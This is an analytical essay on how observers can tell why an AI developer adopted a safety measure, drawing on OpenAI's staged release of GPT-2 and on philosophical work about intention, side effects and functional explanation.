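# Motives and side effects: how to tell why an AI developer adopted a safety measure

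## What the question is and why the answer matters

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) delay releases, restrict access to their systems, publish safety policies and sometimes pause training, and they usually give safety as the reason. A safety measure is any practice of an AI developer that reduces harm from its systems, or that the developer says reduces it, whatever the reason for adopting it. Many safety measures also bring in customers, protect trade secrets or please regulators, so observers disagree about the motives behind them. A motive is the consideration that led the decision-makers to adopt the measure, as distinct from considerations that merely counted in its favour. A 2019 dispute over a language model called GPT-2 shows most of the difficulties of identifying a motive on a small scale.

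### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, a research company, announced one called GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample often took a few tries. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with code for generating text from it and a technical paper, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

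OpenAI delayed releasing the model because it was concerned that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

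In May, OpenAI began calling the approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's first posts had originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

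| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes; private access to larger versions for research partners |
| August | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, and a second model for detecting GPT-2's output |

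OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, meaning they could not publish before a set time. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some news outlets also got limited access to a demonstration version. On 14 February a wave of articles appeared about an AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI's post does not contain that phrase. Nine months later an outlet still used the label when it covered the final stage of the release, under the title *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The Next Web, in *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, called the embargo routine. A critic whose post Zeus News carried thought the simultaneous stories made it likely that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage. They may both be right. A company might brief the press because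 it was sincerely worried or because it wanted headlines, so the embargo is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

Reactions to OpenAI's decision not to release the full GPT-2 model divided partly by profession. According to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype and feared for academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The magazine The Gradient published both an appeal to release the model and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision.

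Several of the best-known criticisms of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could be valid even if the company was sincere. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for work so easy to replicate, but possibly useful as a precedent. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI could have handled the release much better whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Of these criticisms and the charge that the staged release was a publicity stunt, only the latter was about OpenAI's motive.

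### Four questions about one measure

It helps to ask four separate questions about the staged release, because the answers differ: what it did, what OpenAI said it was for, why OpenAI adopted it, and why OpenAI kept to it as circumstances changed.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, and four research partners studied the larger versions in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell, for instance, found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times, though a human had picked some of the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI reported this in August in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and added that it had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size version. So the delay did not keep the capability from well-equipped groups. It is harder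 to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse in public forums, but that could be because the delay worked or because the model was never very dangerous. They did find people discussing misuse and attributed that discussion to the media attention, so the announcement may have prompted some of the interest that OpenAI hoped to contain.

OpenAI's stated reason for its caution has changed. In 2025 the company returned to the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It still cited malicious applications, but it now described its caution as outsized and traced it to an older belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do cognitive tasks as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden jump. Under that belief, the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research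 at OpenAI who had taken part in the discussions about the release, rejected this account. Nolan quotes him as recalling that none of the caution rested on expecting a jump. They cannot both be right about that, and a stated reason is in any case weak evidence by itself.

The most detailed evidence on why OpenAI adopted the measure comes from interviews with its staff. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI developers share their work, Shevlane interviewed a senior staff member whom the thesis calls Cameron. Cameron recalled that colleagues who tried the model in 2018 were worried, and that some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. But withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, and staff wanted to start changing publication habits before those habits mattered a great deal. A further push came in January 2019,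 when Google researchers listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related design, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before others did.

Cameron concedes that OpenAI wanted attention, as the critics alleged, but says it wanted attention for a position on publishing. His account should be discounted somewhat because he spoke at least a year later and had a stake in how the episode looked. However, earlier documents support it. In a report they co-wrote in early 2018, OpenAI staff raised the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, and in its charter that year the company said it expected to publish less on such grounds. An improvised stunt is therefore unlikely, though staff who had long meant to try a new policy may also have liked the prospect of headlines.

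The journalist Karen Hao also accepts that the fear was real, and her view carries some weight because she has written a highly critical book about OpenAI. She told Big Think that the staff most afraid of AI led the effort, and that they wanted time to make sure their model would not kill everyone. Cameron remembers a much smaller worry, about fake news, so even people who agree that OpenAI's staff were sincere disagree about what the staff feared.

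A practice can continue for a different reason than the one it began for. By November 2019 other developers had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer keep much from anyone. OpenAI still carried out the last stage of the release as planned, explaining in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it wanted to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release. This differed from its original reason, at least in emphasis. Meanwhile, other organisations had taken up similar approaches, including the AI company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

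### Company safety practices and their rival motives

Developers have since made their safety practices more formal. A safety framework is a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is a document the developer publishes about a particular model, describing its tests, known risks and safeguards. Under a restricted release, only selected users get access, or everyone gets access but only through the company's own servers. In a staged release, the developer loosens the restrictions over time, which depends on keeping control of the model. When Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).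 In a training pause, the developer stops training a model, for instance until new safeguards are ready.

For each of these practices there are explanations that compete with concern for safety:

- Revenue. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers can charge for access.
- Secrecy. The weights, data and code that a cautious company withholds are also the things that a competitor would most like to copy.
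- Liability. Warnings and terms of use may help a company in court, or shift blame to users. OpenAI's licence for GPT-2 asked people to use it responsibly, and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that line.
- Recruitment. Some researchers want to work for a careful employer.
- Reputation, with the press, investors and the research community.
- Regulation. A company may want to satisfy existing rules, influence new ones or make them look unnecessary.

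The GPT-2 case shows signs of several benefits to the developer. OpenAI ended both its February and November posts by inviting people who wanted to build large systems and think about their implications to apply for jobs. It also testified in Congress on synthetic media partway through the release. These facts establish that the company stood to gain from the measure, but not that it acted for that reason. An observer can believe that a company's fear was genuine and that its main use was marketing, which is roughly how Big Think describes OpenAI's founding mission.

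### What a finding about motive is good for

Knowing why a company adopted a safety measure is most useful in practice for helping to predict how much commercial pressure it would resist. While safety is profitable, a company that cares about safety and one that cares only about revenue may behave alike. They act differently when a safeguard would mean giving up a product launch or a market. In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), three OpenAI staff explain that each developer might prefer to release only safe systems but fear that a rival will get to market first, so all of them invest too little in safety. They did not think good intentions would be enough, and argued that companies are more likely to build safe systems when their economic interests do not conflict with their wish to do so.

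How a developer allocates computing power is good evidence of its motives, because safety research and products draw on the same supply. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI systems more capable than humans. Nolan reports that in 2024 half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company had never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained on leaving that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Most of these sources are anonymous and Leike was a departing critic, but several people gave the same account of a specific promise. This is still weak evidence about OpenAI's motives in 2019, when it released GPT-2, because a finding about motive goes out of date unless the same people, or people who think like them, still make the decisions. Brundage is no longer at OpenAI,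 and Jack Clark, its policy director during the GPT-2 release, had moved to Anthropic by 2024 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*).

Regulators also need to know why a company adopted a safeguard, because they must decide what to leave to companies. If customers demand the safeguard, regulators can leave it to the company for as long as the demand lasts. If it depends on the convictions of a few executives, it may disappear when management changes. If the company adopted it mainly to head off legislation, the company may remove it once the legislation is dropped. All three companies could publish the same policy document, but each would call for a different response from regulators.

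The reasons behind past AI safety measures matter because those measures serve as precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating the evidence itself. Later readers will draw the wrong lesson from an example if they mistake the reasons behind it, which was Brundage's complaint in 2025. If the caution over GPT-2 came from a mistaken theory, future caution looks alarmist and its advocates must bring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. They don't need such evidence if the caution over GPT-2 was a reasonable response to uncertainty. Observers had a similar quarrel in 2026 over calls by AI executives to slow development.

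### The case for ignoring motive

Some writers think it is a mistake to search for motives. In *AI Safety Rhetoric*, Kim (2026) proposes treating a company's intention as a black box and asking instead whether its public statements about safety turn into rules that bind it, and whether someone can later establish who must answer when things go wrong. The GPT-2 release met little of that standard. OpenAI could have published the full model at any time. Its one dated promise was to discuss the strategy publicly within six months, which it did in August.

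For some purposes, a developer's motive plainly doesn't matter. Cohen argued that the staged release slowed research on detection, and whether it did does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI wanted. A person harmed by a product does not need to know whether its maker meant well. Motive is also largely irrelevant when a duty is enforceable. The cooperation paper by OpenAI's staff mentions a European directive that required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder if they wanted to sell in the EU. Inspectors can enforce that rule without finding out whether a manufacturer cared about lead.

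The view works less well where a company writes its own rules and can rewrite them. Kim asks whether a commitment will bind, which is partly a question about the future. Anyone who must answer it before the company has had to give anything up to keep the commitment has to estimate what the company wants. The same OpenAI authors expected conventional regulation to struggle with AI, because the technology moves quickly and developers know much more about it than regulators do. To the extent they were right, some safeguards will still depend on the developer's discretion.

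## Motives, intentions and foreseen side effects

To predict how a company will use its discretion, one has to separate the results it sought from the side effects. Philosophers of action have worked out most of the distinctions needed, usually with examples of one person acting alone. People within a company may have different reasons, but the distinctions are easiest to see if we treat the company for now as a single decision-maker.

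### Having a reason and acting for it

In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair a primary reason. The attitude can be a moral principle, an economic prejudice or a passing urge. For a developer that withholds a model, the pair might be a wish to prevent fraud and a belief that withholding the model will help.

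Having both the desire and the belief is not enough to explain an action, though. Davidson points out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. An executive might want less fraud and believe that delaying a launch would reduce it, but delay only because the servers are not ready.

Davidson thought this "because" was causal, so a reason explains an action only if it helped cause the action. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, had denied that a motive is a cause at all, and Davidson's paper was partly a reply to her and to others who thought the same. Observers of AI companies don't have to take sides, because on either view, having a good safety or commercial reason to act doesn't prove that a company acted for that reason.

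A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, the same act kept the model from fraudsters, academics and competitors. If OpenAI was worried about fraudsters, it may have had no separate reason for keeping the model from academics.

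We can know what someone intended without fully knowing their motive. If James goes to church to please his mother, Davidson notes, we can't yet tell whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it's his duty. Anscombe also treats motive as broader than intention, since it includes revenge, which responds to something someone did, and friendship, which puts an act in a certain light without naming a goal. A developer may intend to keep a would-be poisoner off its service because it cares about the potential victims or because it fears being sued. Its intention is the same either way, so two people can agree on what the developer was trying to do and still disagree about its sincerity.

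A side effect is a result that the agent did not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Knobe's narrower definition, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, also requires the agent to know that the result will follow. Most hard cases about companies fit the narrower definition, because a firm can usually foresee that a safeguard will help its business. The firm may also welcome that help without having aimed at it.

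### Anscombe's question

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. The question still applies if the person answers "for no particular reason", but not if they answer "I did not know I was doing that". O’Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. It suits outsiders, who can question a company but cannot observe anyone's thoughts.

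If one keeps asking why, the answers form a chain. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and he pumps water to replenish a house's supply. In Anscombe's version, he is pumping in order to poison the people who live there. She then changes the case so that he knows the water will poison them, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't one of the answers by which she defines intentional action. But she goes on to ask whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

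A company that says it adopted a safeguard purely for safety, and didn't care about the effect on competitors, makes the same kind of claim as the man at the pump. Anscombe also offers a test that relies less on his word. Someone who does one thing in order to achieve another cannot accept "but if you do that, it won't happen" and still intend to achieve the second thing by doing the first. OpenAI's change of purpose over GPT-2 fits this. Once other developers had released larger models, OpenAI could hardly maintain that withholding its own would keep much from anyone, and it finished the staged release as a test case instead.

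### Three marks of an intended result

Michael Bratman, a philosopher whose theory of intention centres on planning, developed a fuller test using two imaginary pilots. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* quotes the passage at length. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that he will also destroy the school next to it. He has worried about this a lot and concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend to.

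The difference lies in how the expected deaths figure in each man's planning. Plans, as Bratman puts it in *Rational Planning Agency*, pose problems of means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. A result that someone intends should therefore leave three marks on their conduct:

- They reason about how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, and Strategic Bomber does not.
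- They rule out plans that conflict with it. Terror Bomber cannot consistently approve a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school.
- They adjust their conduct if it fails to appear. If the children turn out to have been away that day, Terror Bomber has to think again, while Strategic Bomber can go home relieved.

These marks mostly concern what happens after a decision. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, separates deciding from intending on similar grounds. He imagines a father who cannot both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. To settle the matter, the father has to decide to leave the child at school, not just predict that he will. Rozeboom thinks a fully rational decision also includes the good side effects someone foresees. But an intention shapes what the person goes on to think and do, and people do not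 pursue everything they decided to accept.

If a company's board minutes list "makes copying harder" among the advantages of a safeguard, they show that the directors noticed this advantage and perhaps counted it in the safeguard's favor. The advantage was part of their motive if it tipped the decision. But the minutes don't show that anyone at the company was going to work to make copying harder. Finding that out requires looking at what people there did.

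### An invented case: identity checks on customers

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can help with laboratory work on viruses. Customers who want to use it for biology must send an identity document and name the institution they work for. The developer says it wants to keep out people trying to make a biological weapon. The checks also hinder rivals, who could otherwise open many accounts under false names and train a copy of the model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The developer foresees both results and likes both. To tell which results it intends, we can apply Bratman's marks to what it does.

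| Question | If it aims to keep out bioweapon seekers | If it aims to keep out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What does it work out in advance? | Which requests are dangerous, and how one determined person might fake an affiliation | How many answers a copier needs, and who owns the companies behind the accounts |
| What does it measure? | How often testers who pose as suspicious buyers get through | How much of the traffic looks like systematic copying |
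| What does it give up? | Sales to customers who won't identify themselves, however small | Sales to competitors' staff, however harmless their work |
| What does it repair? | A gap that lets a stranger ask a few dangerous questions | A gap that lets a customer collect answers in bulk |

The most revealing choices are about scale. Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only a handful of good answers, whereas a rival trying to copy the model needs a great many. If the developer waives the checks for customers who buy little, the remaining checks still make copying difficult but hardly hinder someone seeking a weapon. Unless another safeguard covered the small accounts, that choice would be strong evidence that the checks were there to stop rivals. Refusing a competitor's research team that applied under its own name, with good credentials and a harmless project, would also suggest this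 motive, because a developer worried only about weapons would have little reason to turn the team away.

Suppose an outsider shows that forged university letters get past the checks. If the developer wants to stop bioweapon seekers, it needs to close the gap even if the forger copied nothing. If it wants to stop rivals, it can leave the gap alone as long as its traffic figures look normal. If it mainly wants to impress regulators, it will track whatever they look at, and will probably close the gap soon after somebody publishes it.

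A failure to repair a gap is weaker evidence than it may seem. The developer might not know about the gap, or might find that closing it would shut out half of its legitimate customers, and people abandon sincere intentions when acting on them means giving up more than they expected. A developer with both aims would repair both kinds of gap, so cases with several real motives need a further test. As with James and his mother, conduct that fits the bioweapon column doesn't show whether the developer cares about victims or about lawsuits.

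Di Nucci points out that Bratman's story leaves open what the two pilots believe would work. Perhaps Strategic Bomber aims at the plant only because he doesn't think that killing children would weaken the enemy. If he shared Terror Bomber's beliefs, he might act as Terror Bomber does. Di Nucci is arguing against a moral doctrine, but the same doubt applies to the imaginary developer. It may have no interest in excluding rivals today because it believes that nobody can copy its model cheaply. If that belief changed, the developer could soon be using the same identity checks to exclude rivals too. Predicting what a company will do therefore requires knowing what it believes as well as what it intends.

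### When two results can hardly be separated

The marks are useful for identity checks because the developer can stop one group without stopping the other. Some results are too closely connected to be separated in this way. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and have discussed it mainly in connection with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker provided the intention is to save their own life and not to kill.

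Philippa Foot gave the classic illustration, quoted in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, floodwater is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him out of the cave and merely foresaw his death, but she admitted that it is difficult to say where to draw the line. Jonathan Bennett raised a similar problem for the case of the bombers. A terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so one could argue that he intends only that.

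Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, replies that the bomber must somehow produce the appearance of death and has chosen to do so by killing people, which makes the killing a means after all. This seems right, but Delaney also discusses a harder case from Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress has only video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The explosions bring about the surrender, and the deaths contribute nothing to it. Delaney suggests that some pairs of results have a "felt closeness", so that a rational person cannot intend one without intending the other. He concedes that nobody has made the notion precise.

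Others have tried to do without closeness. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. Fischer and his co-authors object with an example in which Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse by falsely telling him there is music there. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Under Quinn's definition, Jack directly produces the harm, although he did not aim at it. They argue that tightening the definition to exclude Jack arguably excludes the terror bomber too. *What have I done?* relies instead on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

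The nearest equivalent for AI developers is secrecy. A developer that keeps a model's weights secret withholds them from both criminals and competitors. Either aim requires the same security measures and the same repairs after a leak, so Bratman's marks will often look the same whichever aim the developer has. Solving the problem of closeness would not help much either. Even if ordinary usage supports the critics, and anyone who keeps something secret from everyone intends to keep it from competitors, that would settle how to describe the act but not which result the company wanted.

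It is more useful to look for a situation in which the two motives would lead to different conduct. A developer that fears only criminals can share its model with trustworthy outsiders, including some who work for competitors, whereas one that is guarding a trade secret will be reluctant to. OpenAI gave research partners private access to larger versions of GPT-2, but this is only weak evidence against secrecy as the whole explanation, because a company can choose partners who pose no competitive threat. If no such situation arises, observers cannot tell the company's motive from its conduct alone.

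### Knobe's experiment on the chairman

Observers' opinion of a result can affect whether they call it intentional. Joshua Knobe (2003) showed this in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, where he randomly gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect follows.

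Of those who read the harm story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help story, 77% said that he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe then ran a military version with 42 people, about a lieutenant who cares about taking a hill but not at all about his soldiers. When his order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said that he did *not* do so intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm stories and 1.4 for praise in the help stories.

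The samples were small, but the result has held up. *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with people of other ages. The explanation for it is more contentious. The review distinguishes explanations that appeal to the everyday concept of intentional action from those that do not. If that concept has a moral element, people are using the word "intentionally" correctly when they answer differently about harm and help. Otherwise something else must cause the difference, and the wish to blame is an obvious candidate. Knobe suggested in 2003 that the asymmetry between praise and blame might explain the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that moral judgments bias our descriptions. Delaney called a similar habit among philosophers "backsolving", in which they decide which acts are permissible and then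 classify the effects as intended or foreseen to match.

Rozeboom's account of decisions suggests a more charitable reading, although he was not writing about the experiment. He holds that people intentionally do whatever they deliberately tolerate. A decision-maker has to tolerate harm to the environment, but not a benefit to it. The weakness of this reading is that the chairman doesn't care about the environment, so he has hardly anything to tolerate.

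Knobe's experiment has limited bearing on judgments about companies, because the chairman tells readers his motive, so they did not have to work it out. They were deciding whether the word "intentionally" applied, and it may apply to results that nobody was aiming for. Bratman denied that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children, but he did not deny that Strategic Bomber kills them intentionally. So the 82% need not have been wrong, and those who gave the chairman no credit for helping the environment were surely right, since he did not care about it.

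If the pattern carries over to real companies, whose motives are in dispute, people will hesitate to say that a company intentionally protected the public with a profitable safeguard, even if it did care about the public. They will more readily say that the company intentionally shut out small competitors with the same safeguard, even if it gave them no thought. The evidence about the company's planning might be equally good or equally poor in both cases. A critic who thinks that excluding rivals is bad for the public may then write that a developer "deliberately" closed the market, while a defender who sees no harm in it calls the exclusion a by-product.

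Observers can guard against this by asking what the developer measured, gave up and repaired before they ask whether it did something intentionally. They can also imagine that a bad result was good, or a good one bad, and see whether their judgment changes. For example, a critic of the identity checks could imagine that the excluded rivals were reckless with dangerous biological data, so that excluding them served the public. She could then ask whether she would still say the developer meant to exclude them. If she would not, she has been relying on her opinion of the exclusion, because the developer's conduct is the same in both versions.

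## When a practice survives because of its effects

What a developer measured, gave up and repaired helps to show what its staff were aiming at, but a practice can outlast those aims. Suppose a company starts testing its models for dangerous abilities because two senior researchers insist on it. Five years later both have left and few of their colleagues share their worry, but the testing continues because the company's largest customers won't sign a contract without a test report. An intentional explanation, which cites what the people who adopted a practice wanted and believed, accounts for why the testing started. To explain why it continued, we need a functional explanation, which cites effects that sustain a practice through some feedback mechanism.

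### Manifest and latent functions

The best-known terms for this idea come from the sociologist Robert Merton. He defined a function as an objective consequence that helps a group or institution adapt. A function is manifest if the people involved intend and recognise it, and latent if they do neither. The standard example is the Hopi rain dance. The dancers say they dance to bring rain, which dancing cannot do, and anthropologists explain the ritual by how it holds the group together.

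Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, objects that Merton conflated whether an effect is intended with whether it is recognised, since people can recognise an effect without intending it, as Bratman's Strategic Bomber does. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, describes a case between Merton's two categories, in which people don't intend a benefit at first but later notice it and keep the practice because of it. Many safety measures that turn out to be good for business probably belong here. A company might publish its test results out of conviction, discover that they shorten sales negotiations, and keep publishing them partly for that reason.

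Finding a function for something is much easier than using that function to explain why the thing exists. As Ylikoski notes, one function of a nose is to support spectacles, though this is not why people have noses. He uses "functional analysis" for describing what a part does within a larger system, and reserves "functional explanation" for the claim that the part is there because of what it does. A list of a safety policy's benefits is functional analysis, though critics of AI companies often present such a list as if it explained the policy.

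Even a successful functional explanation shows only why a practice persists, not why it began, much as natural selection explains why a mutation spread but not why it first occurred. So it doesn't explain why a company adopted a safeguard.

### Cohen's consequence laws

The most thorough argument about functional explanation in social science concerned Karl Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), the philosopher G. A. Cohen found two claims in Marx that seem to conflict: a society's productive powers (its tools, materials, skills and knowledge) explain its economic structure, and that structure strongly affects how those powers grow. In 1978 Cohen proposed that both claims hold if an economic structure exists *because* it promotes the growth of productive power. He modeled this on the explanation that birds have hollow bones because hollow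 bones help them fly.

This looks like explaining a cause by its own later effect. Cohen avoided that by citing a fact that holds beforehand, namely that the situation is such that A would bring about B. He called a generalisation of this form a consequence law:

*If A would bring about B, then A comes about*, or in symbols, (A → B) → A.

The inner arrow has to mean that A would cause B. If both arrows were the "if … then" of elementary logic, the formula would imply that A happens whatever B is, which is absurd. On the causal reading, evidence can count against the formula. Suppose A is the publication of a safety policy and B is a regulator's decision to leave the company alone. The law then predicts that companies publish wherever publishing would keep the regulator away. Observing that a company published and the regulator stayed away would not be enough to support the law. One would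 also need to find that companies are less inclined to publish where publishing would make no difference to the regulator.

A consequence law doesn't specify how the disposition produces the practice. For example, the companies' lawyers might have foreseen the regulator's reaction, or regulators might have closed down every firm that didn't publish. Cohen's main critic, the social theorist Jon Elster, thought this omission was fatal.

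### Elster's five conditions

In 1979 Elster set out what a functional explanation would have to show. He used X for the practice, Y for its function and Z for the group that benefits:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The people producing X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

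Hardly anyone disputes the first condition, that the practice must have the effect. If a company's safety policy doesn't affect sales, sales can't be the reason the policy survives. But showing that a practice has a particular effect often takes work.

Cohen produced a counterexample to the second, though it too looks harmless. He imagined an air force whose suicide missions inspire reckless young civilians to enlist and fly more of them. The practice reproduces itself through its effects, yet nobody gains from it, and the stability of the air force need not be good for anyone. Ylikoski concludes that "benefit" may mean only that the effect helps the practice persist. Companies in an industry could likewise keep one another locked into a practice that none of them profits from.

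The third and fourth conditions restrict functional explanation to latent functions. Ylikoski tests them on an account of why the American federal bureaucracy grew. As agencies grow, citizens have more trouble with them and ask their members of Congress for help. Members win votes by helping, but this keeps them so busy that they leave more decisions to the agencies, which grow again. If members came to understand this loop and exploit it, the growth might speed up, but the loop would be the same. Ylikoski therefore drops the fourth condition as irrelevant and denies that the third is necessary. On his account, a functional explanation cites the actual effects of a practice, whereas an intentional explanation cites the effects that people anticipated. If people observe the actual effects and act on what they observe, the explanation is both functional and intentional.

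Another of Elster's examples shows how an outside party can shape a practice without changing the motives of the people who carry it out. Scientists apply to a defence ministry for money to do research they would have done anyway, and the ministry funds the proposals that suit it. The resulting research serves military interests, although no scientist meant it to. Ylikoski points out that the ministry chooses proposals by their expected results, so its intentions explain why the research serves those interests. Similarly, an AI company's safety researchers may be entirely sincere while its managers mostly approve projects that also improve the product.

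Ylikoski accepts the fifth condition, and it is the one that Elster thought most functional explanations fail.

### The missing mechanism

Elster complained that functionalists write as though the feedback loop must exist whenever a practice has some unintended benefit. In biology, he thought, this is a fair presumption, because natural selection guarantees some loop even where nobody can trace it. No process of comparable generality links social institutions to their benefits. As Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains, the result is a rule about the burden of proof: social scientists who offer a functional explanation have to specify the mechanism, and biologists ordinarily don't. For Elster this meant mechanisms at the level of individual choice and action. (He also distrusted purposes that belong to no individual, a worry that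 bears on whether a company can have motives at all.)

Cohen replied that we can know that an effect sustains a practice without knowing how it does so. He agreed that a good account of how, which he called an "elaboration", improves an explanation, but ordinary causal explanations need elaborating too. We accept that a vase broke because someone dropped it, without a theory of brittle materials. Naturalists likewise had good reason to say that birds have hollow bones because such bones help flight, well before anyone understood genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx goes further, saying that even an atheist living before Darwin could have justifiably made the claim about birds, given enough evidence that organisms fit their surroundings.

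The same entry finds the evidence for Marx's theory patchy, since some societies stagnated for long periods without a revolution. *Can Marxism be rescued?*, a review in the London Review of Books, reports that Cohen came to accept Elster's view that such explanations are indefensible, though this is one reader's account of a position that Cohen revised several times. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms gives functional explanation a better foundation than Cohen's laws do, because an explanation that meets the demand is hard to fault. Mongin, by contrast, thinks that once somebody has shown the loop, it is the whole explanation, and saying that the effect was beneficial adds nothing.

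Harold Kincaid's *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990), as summarised on AcaWiki, tries to make functional claims testable without a full account of the mechanism. Kincaid, a philosopher, divides such a claim into two premises, that A has effect B and that A persists because of B. He suggests borrowing a method from biologists, who check whether a trait turns up in the environments where it would be useful. A social scientist can check whether organisations have a practice where it would solve a problem for them and lack it elsewhere. Such a correlation can be spurious. For example, large companies may have both more safety staff and more corporate customers simply because they are large.

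Philip Pettit's defence, in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996), is that a practice's benefit can explain its resilience even if no selection has ever taken place. People might follow the practice from habit or conviction, but notice what they were losing and restore the practice if the habit weakened. The benefit then explains resilience in the way that a safety net explains why a tightrope walker would survive a fall that hasn't happened. Pettit calls this virtual selection. It suits companies well, because a board that has never weighed the commercial value of a safety team may do so the first time someone proposes to cut it. But virtual selection doesn't explain why the practice exists now, and the evidence for it is indirect until the practice comes under threat.

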